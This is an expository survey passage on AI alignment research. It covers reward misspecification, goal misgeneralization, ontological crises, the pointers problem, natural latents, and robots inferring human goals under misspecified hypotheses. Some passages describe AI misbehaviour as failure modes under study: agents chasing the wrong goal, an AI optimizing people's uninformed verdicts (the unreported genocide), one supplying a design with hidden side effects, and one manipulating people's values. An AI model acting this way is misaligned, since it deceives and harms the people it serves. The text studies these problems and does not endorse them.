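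Mahtani's own explanation is that people already have attitudes to many possibilities they have never consciously considered. You would be astonished to meet another tenant in the flat if you had often stayed there and nobody had ever mentioned one, but hardly surprised to meet one on your first visit to a large shared house. You had not thought of another tenant in either case, so the difference in surprise must come from something else in your mind. Mahtani thinks this attitude also determines how your probabilities should change. She doesn't apply her account to radically new concepts, for which an agent may have no such attitude. De Canson also defends ordinary Bayesianism in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, arguing that awareness growth is always refinement, in which the agent becomes able to distinguish possibilities it previously lumped together.

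*Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper, 2025) raises an objection involving agents that are unsure of their own probabilities. The agent considers several probability distributions and acts on the one it trusts most. Suppose it has 60% confidence in even odds on two possibilities and 40% in odds of two to one. After a refinement, each distribution can be extended in many ways. If the agent splits its 60% equally between two extensions of the first distribution, each gets 30%. If it has only one extension of the second, that extension keeps the full 40% and becomes the one it trusts most. The agent then switches from even odds to two to one, even though every extension preserves the ratios of the distribution it came from. The same can happen to an agent with 99% confidence in even odds if it divides that confidence among enough extensions.

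None of these proposals determines how much the agent should want the new outcome. Mahtani's account might extend to values, since people who have never thought about glued vases may already be disposed to like or dislike them. But a reward function in a computer program has no such dispositions.

### A reward written for familiar terrain

A reward program also has to return a number for every situation, including those its designer never considered. Suppose a designer writes a reward with rules for grass, dirt paths and a destination, and the robot reaches a field of lava. The program still returns a number for the lava, usually zero, because no rule covers it. A robot that takes the reward literally acts as if the designer had considered lava and chosen that value, so it may walk across.

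Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed a remedy in *Inverse Reward Design*. Their robot treats the stated reward as evidence about what the designer wants. It assumes that the designer chose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the training environment, and it doesn't assume that the reward is right anywhere else. If w is a list of weights that the designer might truly place on each kind of terrain, the robot's belief in w is proportional to

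P(w) · exp(β w · φ) / Z(w).

P(w) is the robot's initial belief, and φ lists how much of each terrain a robot would cross in the training environment if it maximized the stated reward. The number β measures how reliably the designer picks good rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written.

If the training environment contains no lava, the lava entry in φ is zero whichever reward the designer writes, so the lava weight has no effect on the exponential or on Z(w). If the robot's initial belief about lava is also independent of its beliefs about other terrain, the stated reward gives it information about the designer's preferences for grass and dirt but leaves it as uncertain about lava as it was before.

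This uncertainty alone does not make the robot cautious. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, and the robot can walk 12 steps around the lava or take a 6-step route that crosses two squares of it. The robot assigns equal probability to a lava square being worth 10, 0 or −10. The average is 0, so the expected reward is −6 for the short route and −12 for the detour, and a robot that maximizes expected reward takes the short route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot judge each plan by its worst plausible reward. In the worst case, the short route is worth −6 − 20 = −26, so the robot takes the detour.

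The robot is equally cautious about everything unfamiliar. If the strange terrain is a new footbridge, the robot makes the same detour and wastes six steps on every trip. If unfamiliar terrain surrounds the destination, the robot may never set out. Its caution also depends on the range of values it considers. If the lowest value it considered for a lava square were −2, the worst case for the short route would be −10, and the robot would cross.

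Kosoy and Pathak's worst-case learners treat the reward as known, so they would not fill the gap about lava. Inverse reward design requires the robot to have a feature for lava, so only the designer can be unaware of lava. A learner whose features omit something the person cares about has a different problem.

### A coin at the end of every level

In the lava example, the designer never specified what lava was worth, but an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward covers every case. In the 2022 paper *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles from left to right. The agents received a reward for touching a coin, which was always at the far right end of the level during training. When the researchers then put the coin elsewhere, the agents often ran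 past it to the end. They still avoided obstacles skilfully, so they had kept their abilities but used them for a different goal.

The reward covered these new levels, since the agent earned it by touching the coin wherever the coin was. The agent could also represent the right goal. It could see the coin on the screen, and agents of the same design ignored the coin less often when the researchers moved it in even a small share of the training levels, around 2%. The agent misidentified its goal because "reach the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward in every training level, so no amount of training on those levels could separate them. Which goal the agent adopted depended on which was easier for the network to learn.

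*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few levels that separate the goals may not be enough. Suppose the coin is out of place in 2% of levels, and an agent that simply runs to the end misses it in half of those. The agent still collects the coin 99% of the time, so a training method that maximizes average reward would gain little by correcting it. The paper studies a method that looks for the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward and trains it on those. The agent falls short by the whole reward in any level where it misses the coin, however rare such levels are.

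"Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret" proves that an agent trained to be nearly optimal on average can still pursue the wrong goal, but that one whose worst shortfall from the best possible reward is nearly as small as possible can't. In the paper's grid-world experiments, methods that try to minimize this worst shortfall were more robust than ordinary training on random levels, though they didn't always find the ideal policy. These methods can choose only from levels that the designer's software can generate. If the designer wants the agent to reach a coin, but the software always puts the coin at the end of the level, an agent that heads for the end has the same shortfall in every level as one that heads for the coin, so training doesn't favor the right goal.

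Another 2025 method changes the agent's internal representation and leaves the training data unchanged. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues identify directions in a language model's internal activity that correspond to unwanted concepts, and remove them during fine-tuning so the model can't use those concepts to fit the training examples. This deliberately merges situations that differ only in the unwanted concept. They look the same to the model during training, so it can't represent the rival goal in that period.

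Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In tests, the method reduced such answers about tenfold without making the models worse at the task they were trained on. But researchers have to recognize the unwanted concept before they can remove it, so the method doesn't protect against a rival goal that nobody has thought of.

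## Keeping a goal when the agent's ontology is replaced

When a robot first thinks of glued vases, it keeps its concepts of whole and broken vases and adds a third. But an agent may also find that its model was wrong and replace it with one built from different states. Its goal still assigns numbers to the old states, which the new model doesn't contain. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*. Until the agent resolves the crisis, it can predict the results of its actions but can't tell how good they are.

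De Blanc gives the example of an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model in which atoms don't appear as objects, it can't apply its formula for temperature. The goal can still be expressed, since physicists define temperature in quantum terms too, but the agent has no statement of it in those terms. A goal over percepts, like AIXI's, would avoid this problem because percepts stay the same whatever the model. De Blanc rejects that option because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes designers want in the world.

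### The corridor with a fifth place

De Blanc's solution is a function φ that turns each new state s′ into a probability distribution over old states s. The value of a new state is then the average of the old values, weighted by those probabilities:

U_new(s′) = Σ φ(s | s′) · U(s), summed over all old states s.

The function φ should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models have nearly the same structure, φ should match their states nearly one to one. To find φ, de Blanc adds a second function that translates old states into new ones, and chooses the pair so that each model can simulate the other. To simulate the new model, the agent translates a new state into old terms, uses the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translates the result back. For every action, this prediction should be as close as possible to the new model's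 own. The two models should also agree about what the agent will observe. De Blanc measures the mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and infinite when the translation rules out something that the other model predicts.

He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Standing at the right end is worth 1, and standing anywhere else is worth 0. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program started from random values and improved them step by step. The best map from ten runs was:

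| New place | Old place it counts as | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right end. This goal survives because the agent can see the right end. If φ matched new place 5 with an old middle place, the mismatch would be infinite, because the old model would predict that the agent sees neither end and the new model would predict that it sees the right end. Splitting place 5 equally between the old right end and a middle place would still add a penalty of one bit.

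The middle places look alike, so the agent can distinguish them only by moving, and the models simulate each other poorly there. In the new model, a step right from place 3 leads to place 4. Predicting the same step through the old model, using de Blanc's numbers, gives place 4 a probability of only 0.36 and the right end 0.50. Translating new place 3 into the old model and back returns place 3 with a probability of only 0.28, so de Blanc's observation that this round trip nearly recovers the original state holds at the ends but not at place 3.

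De Blanc did not try a goal in the middle of the corridor, but we can apply his map to one. Suppose the designer scores the agent on where it is at noon, with 1 for the second old place and 0 for anywhere else. The map then gives new place 2 a value of 1 and new place 3 a value of 0.503, so the agent heads for new place 2 and considers new place 3 about half as good. The agent knows when it is in new place 3, but it values that place as if it were a gamble between two old places.

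Whether this is right depends on why the designer chose the second place. If the designer chose it because it is one step from a door at the left end, the agent should still go to place 2. If the designer chose it because it is two steps from a charger at the right end, the agent should now go to place 3. Both reasons picked out the same place in the four-place corridor, so the old utility function doesn't show which reason the designer had, and a better map between the models couldn't recover that information.

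De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, and it takes too much computation for large ones. It also assumes the agent's sensors, actions and time steps stay the same. His program found several local optima, meaning maps that no small change improves, so an agent that settled on a worse one might end up with a different goal. He suggests one might instead use a single large model, give utilities for only some of its states, and have the agent generalize to the rest. The agent would then avoid the crisis, but its goal would be underspecified.

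### What counts as a carbon atom

The ontology problem remains even when a goal is defined more precisely. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asks for the formula of an agent that would make as much diamond as possible if it ran on an unphysically large computer. He chose diamond because it seems to have a precise physical definition, carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms. This setup separates the ontology problem from the vagueness of human values and the limits of real computers.

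*Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, separates two difficulties. The designers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, since there may be unknown particles beneath quarks. Or they may know exactly what a diamond is but be unable to identify what represents diamonds in the agent's model. The second is likely to arise earlier, because a learning agent may reorganize its model to save computation long before it discovers new physics.

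Suppose the designers know about atoms but not about nuclei. They could restrict the agent's hypothesis space to universes made of indivisible atoms, so that a simple program can always count the diamonds. None of the agent's hypotheses would then contain nuclei. When it sees the results of nuclear experiments, the simplest hypothesis that fits may be that a gigantic computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and feeding the results to the agent's sensors. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside that computer, and its behavior would be hard to predict.

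The designers could instead allow hypotheses in which atoms have nuclei. But the counting program would find no indivisible atoms in those universes and return zero whatever the agent did. Suppose the agent is 99.9999% sure that atoms have nuclei. One plan makes a million diamonds if they do. Another makes a single diamond, but only if atoms are indivisible. The agent values the first plan at 0 and the second at 0.000001, so it chooses the second even though it correctly believes that this plan will almost certainly make no diamonds.

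Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that learning what things are made of should not, by default, change what we value. Someone who values warmth should go on valuing it after learning that heat is disordered kinetic energy. The principle gives no procedure for translating old goals into new terms, and sometimes the old concept doesn't determine the translation. For example, carbon atoms have varying numbers of neutrons, and a goal written before anyone knew about neutrons doesn't determine whether diamonds made of the heavier kinds count, so somebody has to decide. The answer matters little for diamonds, but people face the same kind of question when they learn that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have many of the same ones.

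### The pointers problem

A similar mismatch can arise between a person and an AI that tries to serve the person's goal using a better model of the world. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, treats the person as an ideal Bayesian who chooses actions to maximize the expected value of u(X), where X is the set of variables in the person's own model of the world. Most of these variables are latent. People care about trees, friends and the happiness of strangers, which they infer from the light that reaches their eyes.

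People also care about the real values of these variables, not their own estimates of them. Wentworth's example is paying someone to etch your name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. If a technician removes the plaque just before the launch, you haven't got what you wanted, even though you will never find out. People don't have to think about everything they value, either. If u is a sum of many terms and a decision affects only the third, they need to compare only that term. So a person can value the happiness of someone in Mumbai whom they will never think about.

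For a person acting alone, the difference between facts and estimates may never affect their choices, since maximizing expected value leads to the same ones, as with Kosoy's hidden rewards. A helper can act where the person isn't looking, so it can improve the person's estimate without improving the facts, or the reverse. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In some of these worlds a genocide is taking place, but the pictures rarely show it. The person gives a low rank only to worlds where mass graves appear in the news, and the AI concludes that people prefer genocides to go unreported. Asking the person to rank the AI's actions instead doesn't solve this, because people can't foresee all the consequences. Some actions may not even exist in the person's model, as genetic engineering didn't for premodern thinkers.

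The AI should therefore serve the actual values of the person's latent variables. But some of those variables, such as the happiness of ghosts, may correspond to nothing in the world. The AI will make bad predictions if it plans with the person's model, but its own model may lack the inputs to the person's utility function. The *pointers problem* is to work out which things in the world, or in another model, correspond to a person's latent variables, and what "correspond" means.

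Some readers of the post objected that the ghosts pose no difficulty, since a person who wants any ghosts that exist to be happy can stop worrying if there are none. At worst, they said, the AI would waste some effort, as people already do. Others doubted that people really care about the facts, because people give very little to distant strangers whose happiness they claim to value, and deceived people are often content. The plaque seems a good answer to the point about deception, because nearly everyone would feel cheated on learning the truth. It doesn't answer the point about charity, which concerns how much people care.

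Another objection is that an advanced AI will probably understand very well what people mean when they describe something in English. Wentworth replied that an AI can understand a request without aiming to fulfill it. Suppose a designer trains an AI to maximize how often a person presses a button, and the person promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion generator. The AI may understand the request perfectly and still supply a design whose side effects the person won't notice until later. His critic reasonably answered that this was a separate problem, about motivation rather than reference. Another reader, writing after the release of GPT-4, argued that language models had more or less solved the problem of telling an AI what we mean. If you ask one that controls a robot to pass the butter, it passes the butter on the table. Language models are strong evidence that everyday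 concepts have counterparts in an AI's model of the world, so the pointers problem is less pressing for concepts like butter than it seemed in 2020. They provide less evidence about concepts that a better model of the world would abandon.

### Demski's separation of the problems

Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, thinks people disagreed partly because they had different problems in mind, and separates five:

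- People can't evaluate options well enough for an AI simply to optimize their verdicts, so someone has to define what a better verdict would be.
- Designers can't write out human values in full, so they need a short specification that leads an AI to learn them.
- A person's behaviour is compatible with many different sets of values.
- An AI that somehow obtained a person's exact values might be unable to apply them, because its own ontology is different.
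- An AI that is unsure what people value may have an incentive to manipulate them into valuing something easier to provide.

Demski thinks the fourth, *ontology mismatch*, is Wentworth's main subject. The unreported genocide belongs mostly under the first, because the AI might have a good concept of genocide and still be optimizing an uninformed verdict. The third is a case of misidentified goals.

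Demski uses depression as an example of a mismatch. People talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes various symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. Suppose an AI understands all these links and has no variable for depression, while the people it serves can't grasp the links and just want depression to end. The AI shouldn't settle for convincing them that depression has ended. It also shouldn't fall back on their cruder model, which would make it worse at helping.

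Demski also reworked the ghost example to answer the first objection. In this version, a person justifies honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives by the wish to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy. After learning that ghosts don't exist, they might keep the rules and drop the justification, drop every rule that depended on ghosts, or try to work out which rules they would have accepted anyway. They can't tell in advance which response would be right, and might not trust their own first reaction. An AI that could predict this reaction would still not know what the person ought to want.

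### Translating the goal, or keeping the old ontology

De Blanc translates the goal into the new model, and Wentworth's question about correspondence also suggests translation. This approach assumes that a good translation exists and that structural similarity is a guide to what matters. The middle-of-the-corridor test shows how structural similarity can be a poor guide. Demski doubts that a good translation exists, and would want the AI to fail gracefully when there isn't one instead of using the least bad translation.

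Demski himself suggests letting people judge the AI's model by their own standards. The AI should use a model whose estimates, as far as people can tell, track the real value of what they care about. For example, you might trust a psychiatrist with a Nobel Prize for work on depression to judge how depressed someone is, even if you couldn't follow the theory. The standard must be agreement with the truth, because an AI that aimed to agree with people's estimates could do so by fooling them. This approach assumes that people can recognize a better judge than themselves and can tell whether the AI is trying to deceive them.

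As in her exchange with Demski, Kosoy would keep the old ontology permanently, but only for evaluation. In a review of *The Pointers Problem*, she calls the problem important but not new, since it closely resembles de Blanc's. She also says that Wentworth's model of the person leaves out learning, and she would treat a person's wrong model of the world as a prior, which contains many hypotheses. In her proposal, the reward r applies to the states of a fixed *ontological model*, whose transition rule only limits the possible probabilities. Each hypothesis about the world has its own finer states and a map ι from those states to the fixed ones. The reward in a detailed state s is then r(ι(s)), so the agent doesn't have to translate its goal when it adopts a new hypothesis.

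In the corridor, the fixed model could have three states, "left end", "middle" and "right end", and allow a step from the middle to lead either to the middle or to the next end. The corridors with four and five places both fit this model, so a goal about the right end keeps its meaning after the discovery. But the model can't express a goal about the second place. Suppose we split the middle into a left part and a right part, allow steps within each part, and attach the goal to the left part. The five-place corridor now fits in two ways, because place 3 can belong to either part. The two hypotheses predict the same observations but assign different rewards to place 3, so no experiment can determine which is right. An agent that considers them equally likely values place 3 at 0.5, almost exactly as de Blanc's map does. Kosoy lists such ambiguities among the questions her proposal leaves open.

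The approach assumes that someone can write an ontology loose enough to fit whatever the agent discovers and detailed enough to state the goal. Kosoy also wants the AI to use the person's prior as well as their utility function, so that running the AI makes sense from the person's point of view. She says the AI could still do better than the person because it has different sensors and actions, including the use of a programmable computer, which in effect gives it a richer hypothesis space.

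### Concepts that different models share

A goal would need no special protection from a change of ontology if it used only concepts that every good model contains. Richens and colleagues showed how to recover a model from a capable agent's behaviour. But *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that the recovered model is expressed in some set of latent variables, which might not translate into ours. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove conditions under which a translation is guaranteed.

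A latent variable *mediates* between two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, if neither part gives you any further information about the other once you know the variable's value. It is *redundant* if you can work out its value from either part alone. A *natural latent* has both properties. For two well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium, temperature is approximately a natural latent. You can measure it in either region, and once you know it, the positions of the molecules in one region give you no further information about those in the other.

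Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each uses a latent variable that mediates between the two. By the theorem, Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, X₁ and X₂ each carry the information in it. Any information they share has to pass through Bob's latent, so his latent determines hers. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, since each trivially mediates between the two. If the guarantee holds, Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ and also of X₂, which makes it redundant.

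The theorem also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin with an unknown bias, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and two batches of 1,000 flips. The same side usually wins the majority in both batches. Someone who has seen one batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the other, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair toss. The theorem implies that any latent that mediates between the batches leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first batch. A goal that depends on which side the coin favours should therefore carry over to another agent's model with little loss. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for a goal that depends on the fifth decimal place of the bias, because 1,000 flips don't reveal that digit and another agent can predict the flips without it.

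The theorem requires the agents to agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into parts, and natural latents don't always exist. The first condition matters most in an ontological crisis, since agents usually replace a model because it made wrong predictions. Wentworth and Lorell therefore limit the guarantee to parts of the world where the old theory was right. For example, Newtonian concepts can survive in general relativity to the extent that they describe situations Newton's theory predicted correctly. The theorem also shows only that a translation exists, so the agents still have to find out which of Bob's variables correspond to which of Alice's words.

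Many latents found in data are only *stochastic* natural latents. Each part alone provides as much information about the latent as both parts together, but it may not fix the latent's value. The 2025 post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* argued that whenever such a latent exists, so does one that each part nearly determines. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw in the proof. In *Redux* (August 2026), Lorell proved the result in Lean after a month of work with language models. The total error of the deterministic latent is at most 1,771 times that of the stochastic one.

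A smaller C makes the result more useful. If the stochastic latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, C = 1,771 allows the deterministic latent an error of up to 1.8 bits, which guarantees almost nothing about a yes-or-no concept. Contributors soon lowered C to 96, which reduces the allowed error to 0.096 bits. They also showed that C can't be less than about 1.95, and Lorell's numerical tests suggest that the true value is around 2.

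People often organize concepts in hierarchies, which a single shared variable models poorly. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* allows many latent variables, each labelled by the observations it contributes to. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) gives an example with 36 points that form four clusters in two groups. A good condensation has separate variables for the centre of each group, the centre of each cluster and the clusters' common shape. If two models of the same data both get a perfect score, each latent in one is a function of the matching latent in the other together with the latents above it. The summary shows that agreement between natural latents is a special case of this result. A perfect score requires each observation alone to reveal every latent that contributes to it, which is rare in real data. Eisenstat's theory also covers imperfect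 scores, but *Research directions in condensation* says better-developed examples are still needed.

Some evidence suggests that trained networks find such variables. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) describes networks that represent a hidden common cause of what they observe. When the researchers altered this representation, the network's predictions about the cause and about its other effects changed together, as Bayes' rule requires. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that one type of JEPA recovers the world's true latent variables up to a linear map, for a class of worlds with simple, steady dynamics. Within that class, the guarantee holds only if the latent variables are Gaussian. When it holds, two such models of the same world differ only by a linear map, so a designer could move a goal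 from one to the other by fitting that map.

Natural latents may not exist for the concepts that cause the most trouble. If depression is a network of symptoms, insomnia may directly cause fatigue. The two would then still be correlated among people who are equally depressed, so "depression" wouldn't mediate between them, and a better model might have no variable for it. Grouping the symptoms by when they occur might work better. Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents wherever something persists while everything around it gets scrambled. If a person's symptoms in January and in June both reveal the same lasting condition, and are otherwise unrelated, then that condition is a natural latent. A goal about it could survive a change of model, though the condition might not be quite what people meant by depression.

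## Learning a person's goal when it lies outside the learner's hypothesis space

A robot can share all of a person's concepts without knowing which ones matter to that person in a particular task. People find it hard to write their preferences down as a reward function, so many robots infer them from behaviour, such as a demonstration of the task or a push on the robot's arm while it works. The robot then looks for the candidate goal that best explains the behaviour, but the person's real goal may not be among the candidates.

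### How the inference works

The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning. The robot assumes that the person's reward is a weighted sum of features it knows, such as the distance from a laptop. If Φ(τ) lists the total of each feature along a trajectory τ, and θ lists the weights, the trajectory is worth θ · Φ(τ). People don't always do what is best by their own standards, so the robot assumes only that better trajectories are exponentially more likely:

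P(τ | θ, β) = exp(β θ · Φ(τ)) / Σ exp(β θ · Φ(τ′)), where the sum in the denominator is over every trajectory τ′ the person could have chosen.

As in inverse reward design, β measures how reliably the person chooses well. The person chooses at random when β is 0 and always chooses the best option when β is very large. The robot starts with a probability for each list of weights and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each demonstration.

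Suppose a robot arm can carry a cup of coffee along three routes. The robot considers two hypotheses, that the person cares only about taking a short route or only about keeping the cup away from the laptop. The person actually wants the cup kept away from their body, and the robot has no feature for that.

| Route | Shortness | Distance from laptop | Distance from the person's body |
|---|---|---|---|
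| Direct | 1 | 0 | small |
| Curved | 0 | 0.5 | large |
| Wide | 0 | 1 | small |

The person demonstrates the curved route every time. With β = 2, the shortness hypothesis gives this choice a probability of 1/(e² + 1 + 1) = 0.11, and the laptop hypothesis gives it e/(1 + e + e²) = 0.24. Each demonstration therefore multiplies the odds of the laptop hypothesis by about 2.3. If the robot starts with even odds, it assigns the laptop hypothesis a probability of 98% after five demonstrations and more than 99.9% after ten. It then takes the wide route, which is best for the laptop and passes close to the person's body.

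Both hypotheses fit the demonstrations worse than random choice, which would produce the curved route a third of the time. The robot still settles on the less bad of the two, just as the delivery robot grew ever surer of a single breakage rate for both routes.

### A push that the robot misunderstands

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) studied this problem with a real robot arm in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*. In their opening example, a person pushes the arm because it is too close to their body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but the push also changes the arm's height above the table, so the robot learns to carry things closer to the table. Earlier methods were prone to this mistake because they adjusted each feature's weight in proportion to how much the push changed that feature, and almost any push changes some feature the robot tracks.

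Bobu and colleagues address this problem by treating β as unknown. In the coffee example, suppose the robot initially considers β equally likely to be 0 or 2. After ten demonstrations, it assigns 98% probability to β = 0 and only 51% to the laptop hypothesis. When β is 0, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so the demonstrations can't favour either. A low estimate of β is therefore a warning that none of the robot's hypotheses explains what the person is doing.

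Calculating this joint belief takes too long while someone is pushing the arm. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate β from wasted effort:

β = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

Here u is the person's push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and k is the number of dimensions of the push, seven for a seven-joint arm. Someone who wants the cup lower will push almost straight down, so u and u* are nearly equal. If ‖u‖² is 10 and ‖u*‖² is 9, the estimate is 3.5. If the person pushes mostly sideways, so that ‖u‖² is still 10 but ‖u*‖² is only 3, the estimate is 0.5. The robot converts this estimate into a probability that the push concerned a feature it knows, and the lower that probability, the less it changes its weights. To calibrate the conversion, the researchers told 12 people what to correct and recorded their pushes.

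They then ran a user study with 12 participants. The robot arm carried a cup either too high above the table or at the wrong angle, and participants pushed the arm to correct it. The robot had the relevant feature in only half of the tasks. Each participant used both the new method and a standard one that trusts every push. When the robot lacked the feature, the new method's path was significantly closer to the desired one in terms of its features (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, there was no significant difference (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but their ratings of how well the robot completed the task and understood what they wanted did not differ significantly between methods. One would expect these results from a method that keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't teach it the right one.

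### When a known feature stands in for the missing one

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) later applied the idea to full demonstrations. Twelve people guided a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's three features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right hypothesis. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, the robot's belief spread over all its hypotheses at the lowest values of β. This was the correct result, because the robot had no feature for distance from the person.

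The researchers then had people start from a different position, so that some of the routes that avoided the person's body also kept well away from the laptop. From one such demonstration, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. The same would happen in the coffee example if the curved route were also the furthest from the laptop. Other participants ignored the laptop and took the shortest route around their bodies, and the robot's confidence was low for their demonstrations. When the robot combined all 12 demonstrations, its confidence stayed low, though it leaned slightly towards protecting the laptop as the goal.

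So a low β can reveal a missing feature only if the person acts in situations where that feature and the known ones favour different routes. Repeating the same demonstration doesn't help. Bobu and colleagues add that missing features are harder to detect in a larger hypothesis space, because a robot with many features can nearly always find some combination that explains a single demonstration. This is a drawback of enlarging the hypothesis space, which is otherwise the obvious remedy.

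The method can also give false alarms. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table, a feature the robot knew, most lowered the arm gradually. But the robot's feature summed the distance from the table at every step, so the best trajectory dropped to the table immediately and then moved along it. A single natural demonstration therefore looked poorly explained, although all 12 together supported the right hypothesis. The robot can't tell from a low β whether it lacks a feature or has a wrong model of how people move.

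### Options the person never had

To compute P(τ | θ, β), the robot must also know what else the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts with flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging and high prices. Even if the shopper's real goal is among the robot's hypotheses, the robot will consider it less likely after seeing the purchase.

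Suppose the robot thinks the shopper wants either flashy packaging or good value, and considers the two equally likely. Under each hypothesis, the pack that fits the shopper's goal scores 1 and the other scores 0, and β is 1. Each purchase of the flashy pack then multiplies the odds that the shopper wants flashy packaging by e, or about 2.7, so after five purchases the robot is 99% sure of it. If the robot knew that the shopper had noticed only the flashy pack, it would learn nothing from the purchases, because the shopper would be certain to buy that pack under either hypothesis.

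Freedman and colleagues used simulated grids with a goal and patches of lava to measure how much harm results when a robot is wrong about the options a person had. They compared each robot with one that knew the person's true options, so a negative regret means that the robot's mistake helped.

| Options the robot assumes, compared with the person's | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean regret |
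|---|---|---|
| Fewer | Yes | 0.04 |
| More | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly different | Yes | −0.001 |
| More | No | 0.23 |
| Partly different | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes didn't lead the robot to worse behaviour. But regret reached 24.7 in one case in the bottom row. The worst cases arise when the person's choice is the worst option on the robot's list. Suppose a person can choose only between two long routes through lava, and takes the slightly better one. If the robot's list omits the other route and includes several shorter ones with less lava, the robot concludes that the person likes lava and long journeys.

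Freedman and colleagues also prove that some mistakes cancel out. Suppose the person would make the same choice from either of two sets of options, X and Y. The robot's behaviour then depends only on which set it assumes. If the robot loses 3 points by assuming X when the truth is Y, it gains 3 by assuming Y when the truth is X. When both mistakes are equally likely, the expected regret is zero, which is why the first two rows are mirror images.

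They suggest that designers should err on the side of assuming too many options. This is sensible if mistakes are random, as they mostly were in the simulation, but people overlook options in systematic ways. In the peanut example, the robot assumes too many options. The shopper had only one, so they chose what was the worst option on the robot's list. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed they had also considered one that stopped elsewhere and avoided the lava. The robot's regret was 0.67.

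### When the person is wrong about the environment

A person may also know all the options but be wrong about where they lead. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, describe a robot that can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. Suppose the right-hand switch is the safe one, but the supervisor believes it is the left-hand one. To send the robot to the safe state, the supervisor writes a reward that favours the left-hand switch, so the robot presses it and ends up in the unsafe state. A reward for pressing the right-hand switch would work, but the supervisor would reject it as a mistake. The example proves their impossibility theorem, that there may be no reward function that the person would accept and that makes the robot do what the person expects.

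The proof relies on rewards being attached to actions. The robot can't act in the end states, so it can earn a reward only by pressing a switch. A reward for arriving in the safe state would satisfy the supervisor and also work with the real switches. The example is the reverse of Abel and colleagues' two rooms, where a reward for the right action worked in both environments but a reward for being in a particular room didn't. The theorem is therefore a good reason to reward outcomes when people may be wrong about how to achieve them, but it is weaker evidence that no shared reward exists when the designer can choose what to reward.

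Mechergui and Sreedharan propose that the robot should recover the expectations behind a reward, such as "visit this state" or "never enter that one", and satisfy them in the real environment. If the robot knows the person's model, it can work out which policies the person thought the reward would produce. The person can't have meant to forbid a state that one of those policies visits or to require a state that one of them skips. The robot looks for a plan that meets all the remaining possible requirements. If it can't find one, it asks about the states that cause the conflict.

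In grid worlds of up to 144 squares, the method needed an average of 1.4 to 14.3 questions, depending on the task. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which couldn't ask questions, violated about one to six expectations. But the method was given the person's mistaken model in advance. It also assumes that every state in that model corresponds to something in the robot's model, and the pointers problem casts doubt on that assumption.

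### Adding the missing feature

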